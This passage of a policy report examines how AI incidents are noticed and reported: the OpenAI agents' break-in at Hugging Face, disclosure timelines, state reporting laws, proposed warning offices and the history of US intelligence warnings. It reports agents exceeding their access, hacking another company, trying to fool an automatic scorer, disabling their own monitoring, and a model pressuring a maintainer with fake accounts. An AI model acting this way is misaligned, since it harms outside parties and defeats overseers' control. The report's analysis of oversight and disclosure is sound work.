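The Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the private notice a day later than OpenAI's own dates do. Even during the shortest delay inside the company, the five and a half hours between the alert of 19 July and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools.

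The alert of 19 July concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems, separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. In July, CNAS inferred that OpenAI had not known about the break-in until Hugging Face went public, and the dates that OpenAI later released support this. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken even longer to learn of the break-in.

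### Who could have warned earlier

The internal team that noticed the messages in late May had the weakest evidence but the most *lead time*, the period between a warning and the harm when a response can still help. Many engineers would have seen agents leaving each other notes about a missing file as a curiosity, though unauthorised internet access is harder to dismiss. A public warning would have been premature then, but a message to the people in charge of security would have taken very little effort.

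By 27 June the evidence was much stronger. On-call staff investigated the alert and found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They still advised that the run could continue. Pausing it would have delayed a test. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like attackers, so an alert about one of them looks like a false alarm. A fair judgement of their advice would depend on how many similar alerts the same staff had investigated and found harmless.

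The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July had a third opportunity. OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. According to OpenAI, those leaders did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Yet an internal team had seen the messages in May, and on-call staff had identified the board eight days before.

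OpenAI's technical report and accompanying post of 26 August differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. It writes in the report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have". The company is still reviewing how its staff handled those signals.

In one quick part of the response, OpenAI reported a vulnerability in the server software to the vendor on 6 July, the day after finding it. The software industry has long-standing customs for reporting vulnerabilities, so the staff involved knew what to report and to whom. Nobody had a comparable routine for reporting that agents were cooperating without permission. This is some evidence that a fixed channel speeds up a warning, although a software flaw is also much easier to describe and confirm.

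Better monitoring might have helped too. OpenAI runs automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about the incident. A page also helps only if the person who receives it is willing to stop the run, and the staff on duty on 27 June were not.

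OpenAI's plans address several of these failures. It intends to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It is also building tools to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. A rule on restarting could have mattered as much as one on stopping, because the break-in came out of evaluations that OpenAI had halted and then allowed to resume.

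### What outsiders learned, and when

Hugging Face warned the public first, publishing its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It didn't yet know which model had driven the attack and had not finished checking whether customers' data was affected. It explained what it knew, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, which they could do immediately.

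Hugging Face later corrected parts of its account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists changes to the stated length of the campaign, the description of the datasets and the role of third parties. One correction, on 30 July, clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had taken no part in OpenAI's test. Dubach considers the uncertainty in the original notice appropriate, because the public account changed as the evidence did.

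OpenAI's first post also needed additions. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary and wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". A week later it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that its unreleased model was a research prototype never intended for the public. METR later investigated and reported instead that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

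The larger omission was the earlier activity. On 24 July, an OpenAI spokesperson promised a technical report after the company's review but gave no date (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The public first heard about the message board on 5 August (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), about 71 days after an internal team had noticed it. CNAS quotes an OpenAI employee who had meanwhile told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while". It also cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, who argues that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents that stay within their own systems. OpenAI's handling of the May and June events fits that argument, since it published them only after its agents had broken into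 another company.

METR and Redwood Research provided the main outside check. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, working with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' work. This was too much for people to read, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate.

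OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. They focused on 7 to 13 July, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). So METR's report can't explain why the late-May concern went no further. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls during drafting.

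Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to these terms in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and asked for powers like those of the US board that investigates transport accidents. Another replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved insufficient. Both points are fair, because the report contains much that an outsider could not otherwise have known, including some unflattering details, but OpenAI chose the questions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and ideally to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

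### Other cases in 2026

OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly compared with some other cases. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September, at least two months later and possibly nearly four. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach or slow to disclose it. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A lab that grades incidents only by damage could easily put such a case near the bottom of its list, even though the affected government would want to know at once.

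By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The collection is useful to researchers looking for patterns and to anyone writing a consensus assessment, but many of the cases came late as warnings. OpenAI was faster with two others, described on 20 October, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. It evidently published these before it understood the cause, since ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

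Government testers can also face a choice between warning early and investigating first. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October and reported no resulting harm. In the meantime, it tested a reassuring explanation, that the model had not realised a real person was involved. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test, the attack rate did not fall. An immediate notice could not have included this result, which makes the incident more worrying, but the institute didn't need the replays to know what the model had done.

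OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

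The contrast with 27 June probably has a lot to do with how each decision arises. Someone has to approve a model before it goes on sale, so bad test results reach a person who must make a decision, whereas an evaluation already running continues unless someone intervenes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a running evaluation more like a release decision, at least for alerts that its staff or software classify as severe.

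### The firing of three safety researchers

Employees can also take a concern outside the company themselves. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

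The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

A company can authorise its staff to work with an evaluator and still have good reasons to limit what they share. To protect intellectual property, OpenAI restricted the number of direct quotations from its models' reasoning during METR's investigation. But if Korbak's account is accurate, a researcher lost their job over how they did an assigned task. Deciding between the two versions would require seeing the messages and the exact rules that applied to them.

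The dismissals may affect other employees, whichever version of events is right. Someone who sees a worrying result and is unsure what they may tell an evaluator now has a strong reason to say nothing, or to wait for permission from managers who may not want the result to get out. Evaluators depend on what employees tell them. METR thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data at a busy time, and its report would have contained much less without their help.

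Anthropic's written promises would settle only part of such a dispute. The company promises to protect staff who report breaches internally, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Neither promise covers confidential information, which OpenAI says was the issue in its case. A lab could reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance what its staff may tell a named evaluator without asking permission.

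### The case for checking first

Labs have good reasons to check the facts before they speak publicly. On 19 July OpenAI had an alert about its own systems and no sign of a link to Hugging Face, so a public statement connecting the two would have been a guess. A hasty account can also harm bystanders, as the correction about ExploitGym's maintainers suggests. Publishing the details of a flaw before the vendor has fixed it helps attackers. The agents also produced so much material that even a careful reader could have misunderstood at first why they acted as they did.

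These are stronger reasons to withhold an explanation or a technical detail than to withhold the fact that something has happened. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published notices with acknowledged gaps and later corrected them without withdrawing the warning. Hugging Face's users could replace their access tokens on 16 July without knowing which model had attacked the company.

Both notices, however, concerned a break-in that had certainly happened. The argument for checking is stronger for a signal like the one in late May, when no outsider had yet suffered serious harm and the messages might have led to nothing. A pause or a confidential message suits such a signal better than a press release.

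The lab decides how much checking is enough, even though much of the harm may fall on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face. A review can also take a long time if nobody has set an end date. OpenAI's review took 36 days from the first disclosure, which isn't unreasonable for an investigation of that size, but in late July nobody outside the company knew how long it would take.

Separate deadlines would deal with much of this, with a short one for telling the people affected that something has happened and a longer one for explaining it. OpenAI's new protocol will specify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". The published plan has a 30-minute limit for pausing an agent but no limit for telling the people whose systems the agent has entered.

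## Who in government receives a warning

OpenAI's plan does not specify how soon it must tell outsiders about an incident, except where the law sets a deadline. In the United States, those deadlines come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Companies that operate in Europe face further rules under the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, so a company may have to report one incident to several offices.

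### The legal deadlines

California's law, usually called SB 53, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text that California enacted, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
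- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The first three definitions therefore apply only after the harm has happened. A report at that stage may help prevent a second disaster, but only a report under the fourth definition can give early warning of the first.

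The Hugging Face intrusion exposed this gap. SB 53 did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, considers that a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

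A wider definition alone would not have sped up the warning. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. The 15 days also start only when a developer discovers an incident, and most of the delay at OpenAI came before then.

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version started the 72 hours when a developer determined that an incident had occurred, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains. If the final version keeps that wording, a developer that takes longer to determine whether an incident occurred has more time to report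 it. The act also uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
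| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the recipient must do | Review developers' reports and publish anonymised totals every year from 2027 | Run the reporting channel and oversee the law |

Both states ask only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. California also lets a developer amend the report later. A lab could easily file within a day and correct the details afterwards, much as Hugging Face did with its public notice.

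SB 53 may require few companies to file, because it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In late January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet that definition, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

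### Receiving a report and warning others

After a developer reports to a government office, someone there still has to pass the information to the people who can use it, and SB 53 leaves that step largely to officials' discretion. The Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send. It or the state's Attorney General may then forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety. The list of permitted recipients does not include other AI labs, the owners of computers under attack or the public.

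California has set up a place to receive reports, but its law makes nobody responsible for deciding whether to warn other labs. If a lab reports that its model has found a new way to deceive the software that monitors it, a rival about to release a similar model will hear of it through the state only if an official decides to tell someone.

Some of this caution is justified. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and labs would probably write vaguer reports if they expected them to become public. But the state can share an urgent warning and still protect confidentiality. An official could warn other labs about a type of deception without naming the company that found it.

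The yearly publication will be too slow to warn anyone. An incident reported just after one edition might not appear for about a year, and then only as part of an anonymous total. The totals may be more useful to people writing consensus assessments, who have little data on how often serious incidents occur. But they will not give a warning office the base rate it needs, because they leave out the many weaker signals that never met the legal definition.

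SB 53 gives the state one earlier source of information. The largest developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which can include unreleased models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. At OpenAI, eight weeks passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access and the public announcement of the Hugging Face intrusion, so the episode could have fallen between two summaries.

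### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency, which helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, publicly urged their operators to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the NSA (2026), frontier AI companies had privately told the government about new findings that affect the security of some current encryption. The findings were a mathematical discovery, which is not the kind of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report.

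The announcement followed several days of rumour, and other organisations quickly responded to it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November | The Guardian reports rumours of significant cryptographic findings at AI labs |
| 29 November | News spreads of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which lists 21 members |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses a theoretical attack, found by unreleased Claude models, on two post-quantum standards |
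| 2 December | The NSA issues its warning, and eight technology companies endorse it within hours |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirms a discovery separate from Anthropic's |

The NSA's announcement contained almost no evidence. It did not name the companies or the affected algorithms, or describe the method. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency also did not explain whether the disclosures went beyond what was already public. Its press release did not give the date the companies came forward, so outsiders cannot judge how fast the warning travelled.

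Anthropic handled its own finding very differently, showing the results to the new review group and the US government before publishing them for others to examine (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The group's independent cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The group is a small, quick assessment body. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's members serve in a personal capacity and that its website does not state whether it has any formal authority or how it chooses cases.

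Nobody could do the same publicly for the NSA's warning. The closest substitute came from Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. But the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made the discovery, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC may well have checked the mathematics itself, but outsiders can't easily count its confirmation as a second, independent opinion.

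The NSA had a strong reason to keep the method secret, since publishing it could have helped attackers. Organisations can also follow its advice without knowing which algorithm has the problem, by listing where they use vulnerable encryption and buying equipment that they can update later. An executive order that President Trump signed in June already required most of the work. Agencies had to move their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography, and finish by 2035. If the discovery turns out to matter less than the NSA feared, agencies will have replaced some equipment early, but they won't have wasted all the money.

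Secrecy still led people to fill in the missing facts themselves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who compared the algorithms the NSA wanted removed with those it would tolerate for a while. He concluded that a widely used type of encryption, based on 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. That may be right, but the NSA does not call any algorithm broken or weakened in its guidance, and Matishak and Martin note that none of the algorithms it told operators to remove is approved for national security systems. The existing approval rules could therefore explain the list just as well as a new discovery could.

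Elon Musk went further, writing that older protocols were no longer secure, and the price of bitcoin fell, according to *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026). Yet on the same day as its own warning, the NSA had joined two other US cybersecurity offices in stating that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that by 3 December experts were urging calm and pointing out that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

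Two days after Anthropic's research lowered confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, the NSA told people to hurry towards those standards. Readers could reasonably wonder whether the two announcements concerned the same problem. Whitehouse explained the next day that they did not. The NSA could probably have said so at the start, which would have avoided part of the confusion without giving anything away to attackers.

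The NSA's own advisory was also more urgent than the statement it signed with the other two offices. This would be consistent with joint authorship softening warnings, but the difference may be due entirely to audience, since the advisory was mainly for the operators of highly sensitive networks and the joint statement was for everyone.

Some recipients learned more than the public did. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed and could not yet share all the details. Segal sees the coordination between the labs and the government as a good sign and hopes they will repeat it. For now, a lab that made a comparable discovery in biology or AI deception would have to hope that some agency was as ready to receive it as the NSA was.

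### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In 2024 Joe O'Brien and five colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed a permanent system for such disclosures. They based it loosely on how the software industry handles security flaws, where a researcher who finds one tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

The system has three roles. A *finder*, such as an AI developer or an outside researcher, sees evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. The model might help non-experts make biological weapons, automate the search for software flaws, or evade human control through deception. The finder reports this to a *coordinator* in the US government, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the noteworthy ones to *defenders*, mainly government agencies organised in working groups, each with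 a lead agency. The defenders investigate and prepare a response, ideally before the capability becomes public.

In one of the proposal's two worked examples, a model turns out before release to be good at cyberattacks, and the government and the developer use that ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves an open-source biological design tool in a way that makes it more helpful for designing pathogens. Open-source tools are hard to recall, so governments track the tool's progress and gradually build countermeasures.

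The clearinghouse would often learn of a danger much sooner than California's office does, because a report can be based on what a model can do, before it has harmed anyone. But such a broad trigger could bring in a great many reports. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Some companies might report everything for fear of being penalised for silence, while others might report nothing for fear that the law would not protect them. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, the US service that collects reports of child sexual abuse material, as an example of the problems that too many reports can cause.

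They therefore want developers and agencies to agree on a common language for sorting reports, modelled on a scheme that security teams use to decide which software flaws to deal with first. This is essential to the plan because defenders would soon stop reading the reports if a coordinator forwarded every false signal.

The proposal sensibly makes the coordinator responsible for getting a report to the right agency and the lead agency responsible for the response. O'Brien and colleagues were particularly concerned that nobody in government clearly owned newer risks such as deceptive or highly autonomous models. But if the coordinator wrongly sets a report aside, the defenders may never see it. The system is meant as a minimum, and other routes are expected to remain open, which offers some protection against such a mistake. The protection could be stronger if the coordinator had to tell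 finders what happened to their reports, so that they could try another route.

The clearinghouse would keep its reports private at first, and the December warning shows both why that is useful and how it can go wrong. Keeping reports private would also make a consensus assessment harder to write, because the writers might be unable to cite, or even see, the most important recent evidence.

An office inside the government is also exposed to policy changes. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen the mandatory reporting under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They asked Congress to assign the coordinator, and a role set in law would be harder for a president to remove.

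### A weekly AI risks council

O'Brien and colleagues want each report to reach the agency that can deal with it. Easterly's council, described earlier, would instead be a small group that looks at many weak signals together, including near misses and intelligence about AI capabilities in China and elsewhere. Its weekly classified assessment would set out the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the main gaps in knowledge and concrete steps to reduce the risk.

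Easterly models the council on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brought technology companies, infrastructure operators and officials together at CISA while Easterly led the agency. In the Oman Observer article, Easterly calls the collaborative imperfect and hard, but takes it as evidence that fierce competitors will cooperate on security when the government convenes them. The council would add two things the collaborative lacked: a regular schedule and a person who had to act on the results.

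By meeting weekly, the council can notice a pattern, but it cannot respond in time to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which spread within hours. It might have been more useful in the preceding weeks, since it could have met about six times between the first signs of trouble in late May and the break-in. But OpenAI's representative could have raised those signs only if someone at the lab had passed them on, so how quickly the council can act depends on the lab's internal reporting.

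The proposal's greatest strength is that it makes one White House official responsible for deciding what happens next. But the powers Easterly lists for this official do not include making a company stop a test or delay a release, so the official would apparently need the lab's cooperation to do either.

Secrecy and political pressure are harder problems here, because each makes the other worse. The official would work for a president who might not want an alarming finding just before an election or a summit, and the labs on the council would have money at stake. If the official shelved a classified assessment, few others would ever know. Under this plan, the official appears to be accountable only to the president. Sending every assessment to the intelligence committees of Congress would help, and would create a record that someone could later use to count the council's correct warnings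 and false alarms.

A president could set up the council within weeks because it would not need a statute. The next president could close it just as fast, and labs could presumably stop attending at any time.

### Congress and China

Congress could create a federal recipient for warnings and give it legal powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see something like the agents' messages without waiting for the company to report it. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

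Some warnings also need to reach other countries, including rivals. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

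The channel would work in an emergency only if each country had someone on duty with permission to speak and the two agreed on what counts as an incident. They might manage this for an AI agent that has escaped from one country and is breaking into computers in the other, since both would want it stopped. A discovery like the one behind the December warning is much less likely to be shared this way. The NSA told Britain about it through classified channels, but an intelligence agency that learns of a weakness in widely used encryption has an obvious reason not to tell a rival.

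## What intelligence services learned from separate warning offices

From 1950 to 2011, US intelligence agencies always had at least one separate office whose main task was to warn. They redesigned the arrangement three times before abolishing it. They had to decide who could issue a warning and what should happen when experts on the subject disagreed with it. Anyone designing a warning channel for frontier AI has to decide the same things.

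### From a committee to a single officer

North Korea's attack on South Korea in June 1950 surprised most of the US government. Within weeks the agencies formed a joint group, soon called the Watch Committee, which met at least once a week and reported to the most senior intelligence and policy officials. For most of its 25 years it had a full-time staff, the National Indications Center. *Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1987) draws on three decades of this work. Analysts listed what a country would probably do before attacking, such as calling up reserves or moving supplies forward, then looked for signs of these preparations. They called each sign an indication because it suggested an attack without proving one.

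The committee, the first US warning office, had a staff separate from the agencies' ordinary analysis but no single owner. The agencies still had to agree on what it wrote, so its warnings were as cautious as any other joint report. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) quotes a CIA paper that attributed the "bland quality" of the committee's reports to compromise language that hid the agencies' differences. The committee's remit was also so narrow that in 20 years it had few occasions to issue a strategic warning. It did not prevent a serious warning failure in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel.

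William Colby became director of central intelligence, leading the CIA and coordinating the other agencies, a month before the October 1973 Arab-Israeli war took US intelligence by surprise. India's nuclear test in May 1974 was another surprise. That August, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, complained that important intelligence too often failed to reach him or the president. Colby's staff responded with three principles: policymakers have not been warned unless someone tells them they are being warned; the director should be responsible for warnings, so that someone is accountable; and any special staff should be small and rely on the agencies' existing offices.

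Colby then divided the work. From March 1975 a special assistant, with a planned staff of ten analysts, watched for military moves by the Soviet bloc, China or North Korea that could lead to a confrontation with the United States. Other dangers went to the National Intelligence Officers, senior specialists who each coordinated the agencies' work on a region or subject. They could prepare an Alert Memorandum, a short notice about one developing danger, which the director sent to top officials. A Pentagon official hoped the system would "err on the side of fast reaction and under coordination".

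The agencies produced 15 of these memoranda in the first year, and a review in August 1975 found that senior officials were reading them. The staff of the country's top military officer reported that the memoranda seldom told him anything new but focused his attention on a particular trouble spot. They thought the memoranda would quickly lose their effect if there were many more of them. Colby later wrote that the record included some cries of "wolf" and many solid warnings, a few of which led officials to prevent the event they warned of. However, Colby had invented the memoranda himself, and nobody can reliably count events that did not happen.

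The system also depended on who was in charge. Colby left in early 1976, and the agencies issued no Alert Memoranda for more than two years from that August. The unrest that drove the shah from Iran began during that gap. In November 1978 the press reported that President Carter had criticised the agencies for failing to foresee it.

In May 1979 a new directive created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning and widened the scope of warning from military threats to any event of major importance to US security. The officer advised the director and coordinated the agencies' warning work, according to CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff*. The directive also made every agency and employee responsible for detecting developments that called for a warning, so the United States had formally adopted both a dedicated warning officer and the doctrine that every analyst is a warning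 analyst.

| Years | Arrangement | Who answered for warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | Watch Committee and its staff | The agencies jointly |
| 1975–1979 | Strategic Warning Staff for military threats; Alert Memoranda for other dangers | The director, with a special assistant |
| 1979–2011 | National Intelligence Officer for Warning, with a small staff | The director, advised by the warning officer |
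| Since 2011 | Managers for each region or subject | Whoever covers the subject |

Staffing was a persistent weakness. In October 1975 the Strategic Warning Staff still had no analysts from the State Department, the Army or the Navy. The director later approved moving two professionals and a clerk from that staff to the warning officer, but according to the CIA paper the transfer never happened. An AI warning office that borrowed its experts from labs and testing institutes could have the same trouble, since few organisations willingly lend their best people.

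James Clapper, who coordinated the agencies as director of national intelligence, abolished the warning post and its staff in 2011. Marchio attributes this to the agencies' overwhelming focus on terrorism, which had already reduced the warning office's role. Clapper was also shrinking his own organisation and cutting functions that were neither part of its core mission nor required by law, according to FAS's *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*. The warning post rested on a directive from an earlier director, so Clapper could abolish it himself.

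Clapper still relied on single ownership. *Change and Continuity*, an article published by the CIA, explains that he made one manager accountable for the agencies' whole effort on each region or topic. This works well for a danger that fits inside one topic and that its manager takes seriously, but less well for one that crosses several topics or that the manager has already decided is unlikely.

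### Writing a National Intelligence Estimate

When the agencies want a considered joint judgement, they write a National Intelligence Estimate, their closest equivalent to the International AI Safety Report. A senior official usually requests it. A National Intelligence Officer and the agencies agree on the questions in a paper called the terms of reference, and analysts write a draft. Agency representatives then go through the draft line by line, arguing over the wording and how much confidence the evidence deserves. The agency heads meet to approve the result. The process normally takes months, though the agencies have finished urgent estimates in weeks.

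An agency that can't accept a judgement may record its dissent, with its reasons, in the text or in a footnote. Readers seem to want this. Senior officials surveyed by the director's staff in 1973 preferred to see conflicting views "clearly exposed" rather than buried in hedged language, and a 1977 CIA study of estimates found much the same.

A dissent lets a minority be heard without blocking everyone else, an advantage over the Watch Committee's compromises. But an analyst who sees a danger this week may have to wait months for an estimate on the subject. A dissenting footnote also fails the first of Colby's principles, because nobody has told the reader that it is a warning.

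### Kuwait, 1990

The best-known test of the warning officer came in the summer of 1990, when Charles Allen held the post and Iraq massed troops on the border of Kuwait. The dates below come from a Defense Intelligence Agency chronology that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) posted online, an Air Force chronology on the Pentagon website GulfLINK (1996), an Al-Monitor article (2015), and *When Will We Listen?* by Mitzel (1997), who interviewed Allen.

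| Date in 1990 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Saddam Hussein condemns the oil policies of Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates; US agencies receive unconfirmed reports of a troop build-up |
| 19 July | The Defense Intelligence Agency receives its first reports of two Iraqi divisions moving to areas near the border |
| 25 July | Iraq has more than 100,000 troops on the border; Hussein meets the US ambassador, April Glaspie |
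| About 26 July | Allen has concluded that Iraq will invade |
| 27–28 July | US intelligence warns the Bush administration that Iraq may invade |
| 29 July | Iraq switches on its air defence radars |
| 31 July | The leaders of Jordan and Egypt are still assuring Washington that Hussein's threats are bluster |
| 2 August | Iraq invades and quickly takes the whole country |

Allen relied mainly on images of the Iraqi forces showing their location and size. Many other analysts and officials believed that Hussein was bluffing to get money out of Kuwait. Another possibility was that he would seize only the Kuwaiti part of an oil field that crossed the border, but Allen told Mitzel that the force was much bigger than that required.

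Nearly everyone with more experience of the region disagreed with Allen. Arab leaders believed that one Arab state would not invade another, and British diplomats with long-standing friendships in the Gulf accepted their judgement. Israel's intelligence service had told the Americans that Hussein's earlier threats were meant to deter an Israeli attack. James Baker, then secretary of state, later wrote that nobody expected the invasion because no realistic view of Hussein's interests suggested he would invade. Allen thought analysts often dismiss a sudden change in a country's behaviour as irrational, or miss it because they are looking for what they expect.

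Allen could not persuade the president's national security team, who preferred the personal assessments of Arab leaders. They also had a promise from Hussein. Glaspie testified that he undertook "in very clear terms" not to invade, and that she had warned him the United States was prepared to intervene in the Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*. But John Kelly, a senior State Department official, had to confirm at a public hearing that the United States had no obligation to defend Kuwait. Glaspie's deputy, Joseph Wilson, considers Kelly's public statement the real mistake, according to ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats.

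The warning had a named owner, rested on good evidence and came a week in advance, so it met most of this report's standards. It failed because policymakers didn't believe it. The separate warning office gave them the right assessment but could not persuade them to accept it over the assessment of a president or a king.

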